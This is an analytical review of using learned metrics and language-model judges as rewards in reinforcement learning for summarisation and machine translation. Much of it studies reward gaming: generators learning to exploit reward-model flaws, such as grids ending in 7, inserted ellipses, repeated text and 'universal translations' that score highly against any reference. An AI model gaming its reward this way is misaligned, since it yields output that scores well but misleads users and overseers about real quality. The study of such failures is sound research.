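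Judges are more reliable on single claims than on whole summaries. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language medical summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims but on only 60% of summaries. Small error rates add up, since a judge that is right about 91% of claims gets all five claims of a summary right only 62% of the time if its errors are independent. The annotators also agreed less consistently with one another about whole summaries, so part of the difference arises because whole summaries are harder to judge.

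*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator to condense several sources about a person into a short synopsis. A language model scored the synopses for accuracy, coverage and conciseness, and human annotators verified both the scores and the reasons given for them, which is more checking than most papers do. One of the three rewards tested, based on log-probabilities, led to reward gaming, and the generator trained with it scored lower for accuracy and conciseness.

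## What did learned metrics gain for machine translation?

There are more human ratings for training translation metrics than summarisation metrics, because WMT publishes ratings of the systems that enter its competition. Omissions also count as errors in translation, so a good metric does not reward a model for leaving content out, whereas summarisation models could raise several faithfulness rewards that way. But reinforcement learning for translation began with BLEU as the reward rather than a learned metric, and the early results were discouraging.

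### BLEU and semantic similarity as rewards

In 2016, Wu, Schuster and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's neural translation system, but human raters saw no matching improvement. In 2020, Choshen, Fox and colleagues argued that much of the gain in such experiments came from sharpening, in which the generator assigns even higher probability to words that were already likely.

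The mathematics of the update makes this plausible. Suppose the generator chooses among possible next words *i* with probabilities *p_i*, each computed from an internal score *z_i*. If *r_i* is the expected reward after choosing word *i*, and *r̄* is the average reward over all words, the gradient for each score is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

If the generator's most likely word has a probability of 0.4 and a reward 0.05 above average, its gradient is 0.02. A much better word, with a reward 0.5 above average but a probability of 0.001, has a gradient of only 0.0005. The update therefore pushes the first word up 40 times as hard. This sharpening, which makes already likely words likelier, can raise the average score without teaching the generator any new translations.

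BLEU is also a crude reward. It gives "stepped down" no credit when the reference has "resigned". *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) instead rewarded semantic similarity, measured by comparing embedding vectors of the output and the reference, much as Li and colleagues' reward later did with topic phrases. A paraphrase can therefore score well without sharing many words with the reference. But readers care about more than closeness in meaning, and sentences with opposite claims can have similar vectors, as did the topic phrases "school closures" and "school reopening".

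Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used a metric trained on human ratings as the reward. They argued that reinforcement learning had disappointed because BLEU was the wrong reward. A better metric would not address the other criticism, that the updates mostly raise the probability of outputs that were already likely.

### BLEURT as the reward

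Shu and colleagues wanted to improve the translation that the generator actually delivers. This is the output of beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete one. For each source sentence, they ran beam search to get ten candidates and scored each one with BLEURT. Minimum risk training would then compute gradients through all ten, which takes a lot of memory when the generator and the metric are both large networks. Their contrastive-margin loss uses only the candidates with the highest and lowest rewards, *Y*⁺ and *Y*⁻:

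$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - s_\theta(Y^+ \mid x) + s_\theta(Y^- \mid x)\big), \qquad m = \alpha\,\big(R(Y^+) - R(Y^-)\big)$$

Here *s* is the generator's score for a candidate, *R* is the BLEURT reward and α is a constant. The pair stops affecting training once the generator scores *Y*⁺ above *Y*⁻ by the margin *m*, which is larger when the two differ more in quality.

An older loss compared the best candidate with its strongest competitor, the one that the generator prefers among the rest. Shu and colleagues found this unstable with BLEURT. An invented example with three candidates and α = 1 shows why:

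| Candidate | BLEURT reward | Generator's score | After an older-loss update | After a contrastive-margin update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| C | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.62 |

Both losses raise A, the best candidate. The older loss also lowers B, which the generator currently ranks highest, although B is nearly as good as A. Raising A and lowering B by 0.12 each puts C, the worst of the three, on top. The contrastive-margin loss lowers C instead, so the generator keeps outputting B until A overtakes it, which isn't guaranteed because this loss doesn't compare A with B. In practice, the reward of the output translation still rose.

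BLEURT also gave a more useful signal than BLEU in this set-up. Candidates from one beam search are often nearly identical. If they differ only in words that the reference doesn't contain, BLEU gives them the same score and the generator learns nothing from them. BLEURT can still score them differently, and Shu and colleagues saw steadier progress with it.

One study trained translation models for four language pairs, once with BLEURT as the reward and once with a smoothed version of BLEU that works on single sentences.

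| Translation into English from | BLEU: no reward | BLEU: BLEU reward | BLEU: BLEURT reward | BLEURT: no reward | BLEURT: BLEU reward | BLEURT: BLEURT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

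Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores for all four language pairs but lowered BLEU for three of them, with a drop of 8 points for Japanese. Shu and colleagues report relative BLEURT gains of 11% to 80%, but these percentages mean little because BLEURT has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score, for example, would reduce the Russian gain from 80% to about 6%. It is more informative to compare the gains with the standard deviation of BLEURT scores across the untrained generators' translations, which was 0.48. The gains are between 0.02 and 0.14 standard deviations, so the average score rose only slightly compared with the ordinary variation between translations.

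Crowd workers then compared pairs of translations for three of the languages, with 50 sentences per language and three workers per sentence. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether any meaning is missing). The table gives the percentage of sentences across all three languages that each side won by majority vote. Most of the remaining sentences were ties.

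| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward against no reward | 24 / 22 | 21 / 21 | 23 / 17 |
| BLEU reward against no reward | 26 / 16 | 21 / 17 | 22 / 16 |
| BLEURT reward against BLEU reward | 27 / 23 | 23 / 23 | 25 / 22 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that the BLEURT reward tends to improve adequacy and coverage. The results point in that direction, but the margins are small. A coverage split of 23% to 17% in 150 sentences is about 35 wins to 25, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven roughly a quarter of the time. On adequacy, the BLEURT-trained generator led the original by only 2 points, while the BLEU-trained generator led it by 10, although BLEU was supposed to be the poor reward. When workers compared the two trained generators directly, the BLEURT-trained one won narrowly. The samples are too small to show which reward is better.

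The workers also judged each translation mainly by comparing it with the human reference, because few of them could read the source language. BLEURT compares translations with the reference too, so a mistake in the reference would distort both the workers' judgments and BLEURT's scores.

### Why a fall in BLEU may not mean harm

The human ratings show that BLEU can fall sharply without an equally large fall in quality. The BLEURT-trained Japanese generator changed an average of 12 words per sentence, out of about 26, and lost 8 BLEU points. Workers judged its adequacy better in 26% of cases and worse in 29%, and it had small leads on fluency and coverage. A sample of fifty sentences would have revealed a collapse in quality, but it is too small to rule out moderate harm.

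BLEU can fall without harm because it measures agreement with one wording, and a sentence usually has many correct translations. Take the reference "the minister resigned on Friday after the vote" once more, with two possible translations:

- "the minister resigned on **Monday** after the vote"
- "the minister **stepped down** on Friday **following** the vote"

The first gets the day wrong but matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 sequences of four. Its BLEU score is

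$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{5}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{1/4} = 0.50$$

The second is correct but matches no sequence of three or four words, so its score is 0. BLEU pools the counts across a whole test set before multiplying, so one paraphrase can't bring the total to zero. But a generator that paraphrases more often will still match fewer sequences and score lower.

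Next-word prediction also gives the original generator an advantage on BLEU, because the generator learns the wording habits of the people who translated the training data, and similar habits often appear in the test references. Any training that weakens these habits lowers BLEU, even if the new wording is just as good.

BLEU can fall whether translations get better or worse, so someone has to read them to find out which. Shu and colleagues read 40 translations in which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3 points. They judged 25 to be better, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In most of the better ones, the generator had chosen a word closer in meaning to the reference, such as "latest" instead of "modern" where the reference had "recent". BLEU treats both words as equally wrong. This is evidence that BLEURT is usually right when the two metrics disagree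 strongly, although it comes from the researchers' own reading, and they noticed that rare words could produce BLEURT scores that made no sense.

### Rewarding single words

BLEURT gives one number for a whole translation, but newer metrics can also mark where the errors are. One of these is xCOMET, a member of the COMET family, which labels stretches of text as minor, major or critical errors. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned these labels into a reward for each word: 8 for a correct word, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major error and 1 for a critical one. If the generator splits a word into several tokens, each token gets the word's reward.

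Suppose the source says the minister resigned on Friday after the vote, and the generator writes "The minister resigned on Monday after the voting". The wrong day is a major error, and the awkward "voting" is a minor one.

| | The | minister | resigned | on | Monday | after | the | voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Reward minus a baseline of 7.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |

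The average reward is 54/8 = 6.75. A sentence-level method with the same baseline would multiply the update for all eight words by 6.75 − 7.5 = −0.75, which makes "minister" less probable along with "Monday". The word-level method makes the six correct words slightly more probable and reduces the probability of "Monday" most. The fixed baseline of 7.5 is a simplification, since Ramos and colleagues used PPO, in which the baseline varies from word to word.

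All four rewards are positive, so a longer translation can receive a higher total. A perfect eight-word translation scores 64, and adding four words that are all major errors would raise the total to 72. Ramos and colleagues expect PPO's limit on update size to reduce this length bias.

The study compared word-level and sentence-level rewards on three generators: NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and two larger language models, Tower and Gemma. All three were fine-tuned on human translations before the reinforcement stage. The results below are for NLLB from English to German. Two professional translators rated 200 of these translations from 0 to 100, and the last column averages their ratings.

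| Training | BLEU | xCOMET | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | BLEURT | Translators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.07 | 94.97 | 87.18 | 72.57 | 76.35 | 59.4 |
| Preference learning with xCOMET | 42.30 | 95.31 | 87.02 | 73.08 | 76.70 | 56.4 |
| Sentence-level xCOMET reward | 43.09 | 95.55 | 87.18 | 72.84 | 76.72 | 62.2 |
| Word-level xCOMET reward | 42.63 | 96.18 | 88.27 | 75.16 | 77.60 | 61.5 |
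| Human references | – | – | – | – | – | 68.0 |

The translators rated both reward-trained systems above the fine-tuned one, and both closed between a quarter and a third of the gap to the human references. This is better evidence than Shu and colleagues had, because the raters were professionals and the baseline was already strong. The system trained on the word-level reward scored highest on all four neural metrics, but the translators rated it no higher than the one trained on the sentence-level reward.

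The row for preference learning is a clearer warning. The method, CPO, is similar to DPO and trains on pairs of translations ranked by xCOMET. Three of the four neural metrics scored it above plain fine-tuning, but both translators scored it below. Agreement among the neural metrics is weak confirmation because they are so similar. COMET-22 and CometKiwi belong to the same family as xCOMET, and BLEURT, though designed separately, was also trained on WMT ratings. If they all overrate the same kind of translation, their scores will all show the same false gain.

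In a second human study, Tower's translations of texts up to about 1,000 characters long averaged 82.6 points with word-level rewards and 80.3 with sentence-level ones. The advantage was larger for longer texts, which fits the reasoning behind the method. A sentence-level penalty for one wrong word also penalises 9 correct words in a 10-word sentence and 99 in a 100-word passage. The study did not include a system fine-tuned without a reward, so it shows the advantage of word-level rewards over sentence-level ones but not the total gain from either.

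No human raters judged the translations for the remaining results, which include German to English, both directions between English and French, and all the experiments with Gemma. BLEU usually rose or fell by less than a point or two, so the evidence for these gains comes mainly from neural metrics related to the reward.

In the French results, chrF, which counts shared character sequences, oddly fell from 67.59 to 60.07 with the word-level reward, while BLEU rose from 45.63 to 46.58. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the reward favoured whole words over characters. However, chrF fell by about the same amount in other word-level runs that barely changed any other metric, so they could also have calculated chrF differently for the word-level runs.

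The gains also depend on the number assigned to each error severity. Ramos and colleagues tested several sets of numbers on English-to-French translation, where fine-tuning alone scored 86.01 on COMET-22.

| Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

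The second row is the usual scale for human error counts, and it produced no gain. Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their own scale to its gradual steps. That can't be the whole explanation, since the fourth row is just as gradual and puts the severities in the same order. The largest step in the first row separates correct words from minor errors, which are probably the most common errors in a good system's output, while the largest step in the fourth separates major errors from critical ones. The two scales also differ in sign, so one favours longer translations and the other shorter ones. Since these results come from the same test set as the main French results, the choice of scale may have inflated the gain reported there.

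Word-level scoring is also slow. xCOMET took 0.08 seconds per token, about 390 times as long as BLEU, so a 30-token translation takes about two and a half seconds to score unless many are scored in parallel.

### Large language models as translators

Since 2025, most reinforcement learning for translation has used language models with 7 billion parameters or more, trained with GRPO. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) describes several examples. *R1-T1* used a COMET reward to teach a model to write out its reasoning before it translates. *MT-R1-Zero* combined BLEU with CometKiwi, which scores a translation from the source alone, and reported results comparable to those of commercial systems on unfamiliar kinds of text. It did not fine-tune the model on human translations before reinforcement learning, as Attia and Fikri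 note. *SSR-Zero* had the model score its own translations and combined those scores with COMET's.

Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes two translation models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, trained with rewards from a language-model judge. The judge uses a rubric to score accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural appropriateness and readability, and a weighted combination of the five scores is the reward for GRPO. Tencent introduced the rubric to replace a single overall score, arguing that separate scores give the generator more precise feedback.

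A rubric makes the trade-offs explicit but does not remove them. Suppose its five parts have equal weight and are each scored from 0 to 1. A fluent translation with a serious mistake might score 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for everything else, an average of 0.88. An accurate but slightly clumsy one might score 0.7 for both fluency and readability and 1 for the rest, which also averages 0.88. Clumsiness counts twice because fluency and readability measure nearly the same thing, so the reward would not favour the accurate translation.

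The evaluation used xCOMET and CometKiwi, neither of which was the reward, so it is more independent than testing a model on the metric it was trained with. On the 2025 WMT test set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.616 on xCOMET, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro at 0.551 and Tencent's previous model at 0.602. The 0.014 gain over the previous model is the closest available estimate of what the rubric added, because both used GRPO, but they may differ in other ways. The two metrics also disagree in some cases. For translation between Mandarin and minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, Tencent's model scored higher than Gemini on xCOMET (0.617 to 0.592) but much lower on CometKiwi (0.446 to 0.527).

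Human experts rated only the smaller model, on translation between Chinese and English. It averaged 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.69 for Microsoft's translator and 2.34 for Google's, so the finished model is competitive with commercial services. The ratings don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the model had also gone through specialised pretraining, fine-tuning and a stage in which it learned to imitate the larger model. Rating the version from just before the reinforcement learning stage as well would have isolated the effect of that stage.

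### Languages with little training data

Learned metrics could help most with languages that have few human translations to learn from. *MERIT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers translation into Chinese from Filipino, Indonesian, Lao, Burmese and Vietnamese. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that judges translations, instead of training the translator this way. The judge reads a source sentence and its translation, writes an assessment and gives a score from 0 to 100. Its reward is 2 if the score equals an expert's, 1 if it is within 10 points, and 0 otherwise. The trained judge then scores the translation data, and the translator learns by ordinary next-word prediction from the pairs that score above a threshold.

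If the expert's score is 80, the judge receives a reward of 1 for a score of 72 and nothing for a score of 92. This wide tolerance rewards guessing. If most expert scores lie between 70 and 90, a judge that always outputs 80 will nearly always receive at least 1, even though its scores cannot separate good pairs from bad ones.

The judge evidently learned more than that, because its selection helped. A 3-billion-parameter translator trained on the 9,126 sentence pairs it kept, out of 40,000, scored 18.23 on an average of BLEU and chrF, compared with 15.53 when trained on all the pairs. Adding translations from larger language models raised the score to 19.94. The translator never trains directly on the judge's score, so training can't teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes, and BLEU and chrF are independent of the judge. However, the results include no human ratings of the final translations.

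Lu and colleagues claim that their model surpasses the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. Its BLEU scores are higher for Filipino, Indonesian and Vietnamese, but much lower for Lao (5.15 against 15.86) and Burmese (4.56 against 20.83). Filtering can remove bad examples, but it can't make up for a translator's very limited ability in a language.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained the translator itself, using versions of NLLB with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. These are encoder–decoder models, in which one network reads the source and another writes the translation, and they need less computing power than large language models. The reward is the average of two scores that require no reference:

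$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_{\text{LaBSE}} + r_{\text{CometKiwi}}\big)$$

LaBSE turns sentences from different languages into vectors in a shared space, so the first term measures how close the translation is to the source in meaning. The semantic-similarity reward of 2019 was similar but compared the translation with the reference instead. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues included the LaBSE term to stop the generator from learning to produce fluent translations with a different meaning. Both models were trained on parallel texts before being used as rewards, but the reinforcement stage needs only English sentences, and about 1,000 were enough.

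The larger NLLB model improved on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, for all 13 target languages. The gains ranged from 0.12 points for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese, with a median of 1.13. These gains are more credible than a rise in COMET would be, because chrF++ compares the output with human references and was not part of the reward. For Yoruba, however, COMET-22 fell slightly, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward gaming.

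People then compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages, without being told which came from the trained model. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 68% of pairs and the original model's in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by 0.4 to 2 points, they had no significant preference. With only 50 pairs per language, and possibly many ties, a small real improvement could easily have gone undetected, but it would also have been small enough for most users to miss.

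The Traditional Chinese result may be a special case. NLLB often confuses Traditional with Simplified Chinese and mixes the two scripts, so part of the gain could come from using the right script more consistently. Readers would notice that improvement at once, but it would not carry over to other languages.

This exception also affects the paper's main recommendation. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say that gains are largest where the original model is weakest, and advise using the method for such languages. But in their own results, once Traditional Chinese is excluded, languages with higher original scores tended to gain more (rank correlation +0.67). Swahili had the highest original score, 59.0, and gained 2.30 points, while Yoruba started at 24.5 and gained almost nothing. A likely reason is that the reward models are also weak in the neglected languages.

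Longer training ruined the Tibetan translations. The best version from earlier in a 10,000-step run improved on the original model, but chrF++ later fell below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnified meaningless differences once all the translations in a group received nearly the same reward. They recommend testing the model regularly on held-out sentences and keeping the best version. This requires at least a few reference translations, and the language was chosen because these are scarce.

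Models can also be trained without references or a learned metric. Attia and Fikri had NLLB translate English sentences into another language and back, and rewarded it for matching the original English, as measured by chrF++. This raised the 600-million-parameter model's chrF++ score on human references by between 0.9 and 4.5 points in six languages, including Wolof, Dyula and Central Aymara. The CometKiwi experiments used different languages, so the results don't show which method is better, and no human judged the translations. But the gains are similar, and the reward works for languages that no learned metric covers, because it only has to compare English with English.

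When Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with BLEURT for this comparison, the BLEURT scores rose while the Central Aymara translations collapsed. Shu and colleagues had used the same metric as a reward without this failure. Their generator learned only from the ten most probable candidates in each beam search, whereas Attia and Fikri's generator sampled at a high temperature, which produces many more unusual texts that BLEURT can score wrongly.

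## Which flaws in a metric do generators learn to exploit?

A generator can exploit a metric only where the metric gives bad outputs high scores. When training makes such outputs common, the result is reward gaming. Pang and colleagues trace it to three faults in the ratings from which a metric learns:

- Annotators label a whole group of examples wrongly. If careless annotators approve every long paragraph, the metric learns to favour length.
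- A feature that has nothing to do with quality happens to accompany high ratings. If every rated translation that mentions the United Nations is a good one, the metric may reward the phrase itself.
- The ratings leave out some kind of text. The metric still gives such text a score, but nothing in its training determines whether that score is high or low.

### A controlled test with Sudoku

Real ratings can contain several of these faults at once, and nobody knows them all. Pang and colleagues therefore planted one fault at a time in a Sudoku task, where a few lines of code can check whether an answer is correct, which no program can do for a summary. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, each holding a digit from 1 to 9, and is valid if no row, column or 3×3 box repeats a digit. The generator, a tiny network with 43,000 parameters, reads the first 36 to 80 cells and writes the rest. The reward is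 a classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid is valid.

To imitate labelling errors, the researchers trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of those labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, or 0.05% of all the examples. All 500 ended in 7, and no other training grid did. The classifier classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it accepted every one of 1,000 complete invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the generator soon ended about 85% of its grids with a 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that about 80% of the grids were valid, but the true figure never reached 15%.

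A generator trained to predict the next cell, from the same half-million grids labelled valid, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. The 500 bad grids did it little harm because they were only one in a thousand of the examples it imitated. They did far more damage through the reward, because the classifier learned from them that any complete grid ending in 7 is valid.

For the accidental correlation, the classifier learned from 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all correctly labelled. Nine random digits almost always include a repeat (the chance of none is 9!/9⁹ ≈ 0.0009), so checking the last row alone for repeats separates the two groups almost perfectly. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy. The table shows what the generator wrote in its first 1,500 training steps.

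| Last nine digits | Grid | Number sampled | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeat | Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| No repeat | Invalid | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Repeat | Invalid | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Avoiding repeats in the last nine digits raises the reward by about 0.3, while getting the whole grid right adds only another 0.016. Of the grids without repeats there, 92.8% were invalid.

To test outputs unlike any that had been rated, they trained a classifier only on grids that ended in 1. It was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids of the same kind. It accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. The generator's reward again rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

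In these experiments, Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward because they wanted to demonstrate gaming. The results show how badly training can go, but a developer who watched the true quality would have chosen a different penalty.

### Words that experts rarely mark as errors

Accidental correlations also occur in real ratings. Experts marked up to five of the most serious errors in each of one set of WMT Chinese-to-English translations. Pang and colleagues used these marks to train a scorer that estimates the probability that each word or punctuation mark is free of error, then used its estimates as word-by-word rewards for a translation model.

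The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked, so the scorer gave an ellipsis a reward close to 1 almost anywhere. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The total reward also rose, but BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

In another run, the generator overused "conduct". The word makes up only 0.01% of the words in the rated data, and the experts had left about 95% of its occurrences unmarked. Where the reference says that 66 countries have reported evidence of Zika transmission, the generator wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run, it overused "in accordance with".

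The experts' labels were probably right. Translation systems mostly write an ellipsis where the source has one, so experts seldom have a reason to mark it as an error. But those labels only show that ellipses are correct where systems normally put them, and the scorer treated them as correct everywhere. Once the generator began inserting them elsewhere, ellipses no longer correlated with correct translation.

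Different runs settled on different words, so Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one word would only lead the generator to another, perhaps less noticeable one. A slight preference for vague verbs, for example, could easily go unnoticed, unlike ellipses in three quarters of the translations.

A generator cannot exploit every accidental correlation. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that average human ratings in the WMT data range from 0.51 to 0.91 depending on the language pair, and that COMET picks up such differences. When they removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German training examples, COMET's average score for the same German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. This makes scores hard to compare across languages, but a generator gains nothing from it as long as it translates into the requested language, because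 it shifts the scores of all candidates for a source sentence equally and cancels when training compares them.

### Outputs that nobody rated

Generators can exploit a metric by producing summaries of a length missing from the rated data. *AgreeSum* (Pang, Lelkes and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task of summarising only what a set of about four articles on one event all support, and included human judgments of whether an article supports a summary. In the later work on reward gaming, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on these judgments, which reached 79% accuracy, and used it as the reward for a summariser. More than 90% of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long, although the shortest summary in the rated data had seven.

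The classifier may have been correct, because a summary that is only a name contains no claim that an article could fail to support, so a more accurate classifier might not have helped. Pasunuru and Bansal's length ratio was meant to prevent such short summaries. The smallest RLEF model also shortened its summaries, though far less severely.

Repetition in long translations is a clearer case of a metric that fails on unfamiliar text. Pang and colleagues trained a German–English generator on a small version of BLEURT, and its average score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5. They then measured repetition in translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens, as the share of three-word sequences that had already occurred in the translation. For example, "You know and you know and you know" contains six such sequences, three of them repeats, so its repetition is 50%.

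Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's rated data had more than 40% repetition, and only about one in 10,000 was longer than 180 tokens. Among the generator's translations of long sentences, those with more than 40% repetition averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, while those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. BLEURT therefore did not discourage repetition, and the translations grew more repetitive as the generator's training continued. Stronger KL penalties did not solve the problem.

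The rise from 63.9 to 65.5 is an average over all test sentences, few of which are that long. Shorter translations may really have improved, so an average can hide a severe fault in a small group of outputs.

Zouhar and colleagues tested an even more extreme output, the empty translation, which conveys none of the source's meaning and should score 0. The 2022 version of COMET gave empty translations average scores between 0.34 and 0.39 in four language directions, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for a real system. The reference-free version, CometKiwi, gave them 0.54 for German to English, and 8 of the system's 550 real translations scored lower than an empty line. Translations into the wrong language can score higher still. COMET's training data consisted of translations that working systems had submitted to WMT, so it probably contained no empty ones rated 0. A generator would seldom gain by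 writing nothing, but these scores show that a metric's behaviour on ordinary translations is a poor guide to its behaviour on other outputs.

### Translations that match any reference

In the cases so far, the output was still related to its source. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* reports a more complete failure. Its experiments used minimum risk training to optimise six metrics in turn, for translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions.

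When BLEURT was the reward, the English–German generator translated 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences as one of two almost identical German texts. Both say that the hotel had an excellent location and kind, helpful staff, whatever the source was about. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. The paper calls such outputs universal translations because they score highly against any reference.

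The table shows how much scores had changed for English to German when the rewarded metric peaked. BERTScore compares the two texts word by word, using vectors from a pretrained model. BARTScore measures how probable one text is given the other, according to a language model. UniTE is similar to COMET. Some scores can fall by more than 100% because they can become negative.

| Reward | Change in the reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
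|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | −0.4% | +3% |

Generators trained with BARTScore as the reward learned to exploit it in all six translation directions. For German to English, the two most frequent outputs were the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Training on BLEURT harmed translation out of English, but in translation into English it mostly raised the other learned metrics too. This may help explain why BLEURT worked better for Shu and colleagues, who trained only generators that translate into English. They chose candidates by beam search, but that is not enough to prevent exploitation, because these experiments also used it.

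A generator can exploit a flaw only if the metric overrates a text and the generator can find that text. The English–German training data contain many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the generator could already produce this kind of text easily. The paper suggests that BLEURT does not penalise it because BLEURT's own training data, including the synthetic part, come from similar collections. BARTScore is based on a language model's probabilities, so it can overrate repeated simple words, which are easy to predict. With one BARTScore variant, the generator could also add a fixed string, called a universal suffix, to a correct translation without lowering its score.

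COMET, UniTE and BERTScore caused no collapse, and the paper considers them more robust. However, that conclusion depends on agreement among automatic metrics. COMET and UniTE are built on the same pretrained model, so they may share faults that comparing them would not reveal, as the paper acknowledges. The 32% fall in BLEU with UniTE is also hard to interpret without human ratings.

Universal translations occur when the generator gives many sources the same translation. The proposed fix is to bring back information about individual words, either by mixing ordinary next-word training into the loss or by combining BLEURT with BERTScore. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore stopped the universal translations, and so did combining it with COMET, perhaps because BLEURT and COMET have different weaknesses. However, combining metrics would not reveal a flaw that they all share.

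### Searching for flaws without training

Full training is an expensive way to find a metric's weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found some in COMET by searching among a generator's existing outputs. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence and selected the one that COMET scored highest on average when the samples served in turn as the reference:

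$$y^* = \arg\max_{h \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} \text{COMET}(x, h, h')$$

Here *C* is the set of samples and *x* is the source. The method favours translations that the metric scores as similar to the others. If most samples contain the right date, a metric that is sensitive to dates should lead the method to select a translation with that date. In one example, a musician left his band in 1970, but the method, using COMET as the metric, selected a translation that gave the year as 1980.

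They repeated the search with other metrics and checked by hand every number that a program had flagged as wrong. They confirmed errors in 4.4% of the numbers when selecting with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed expert ratings. Selecting with COMET also produced more misspelled or wrong names, such as "Tebboene" for the Algerian president Tebboune.

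Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much each kind of error costs. They took a human translation, changed one item in it and recorded the change in its average COMET score against the 100 samples:

| Item changed | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Number | −0.037 |
| Name | −0.068 |
| Other noun | −0.232 |

An error in a noun lowers the score about six times as much as an error in a number. Replacing one human translation with another changed the score by an average of 0.111, up or down. If smoother phrasing adds 0.10 and a wrong date subtracts 0.04, a translation with both scores 0.06 higher than one with neither.

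In the 2021 WMT evaluation of metrics, COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than one with altered numbers. It can detect a wrong number when little else differs, but it gives the error too little weight. During training, samples differ in many ways, so a generator can become less accurate on numbers and still receive a higher reward.

The noisy samples don't fully explain this weakness. When Amrhein and Sennrich used two human translations as references, changes to nouns still lowered the score about five times as much as changes to numbers. But they studied only German and English and these early versions of COMET. They also found fewer wrong numbers in ordinary beam-search output than in any of the translations selected this way. The weakness therefore matters most when a system selects from or trains on more varied samples.

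### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal these flaws

A rare flaw barely lowers a metric's held-out accuracy, and one learned from labelling errors can even raise it. In the Sudoku experiment with such errors, about 25 of the 50,000 held-out grids would be invalid grids that ended in 7 but were labelled "valid". Accepting them counted as correct, so a classifier that rightly rejected them would have had a measured accuracy 0.05 percentage points lower.

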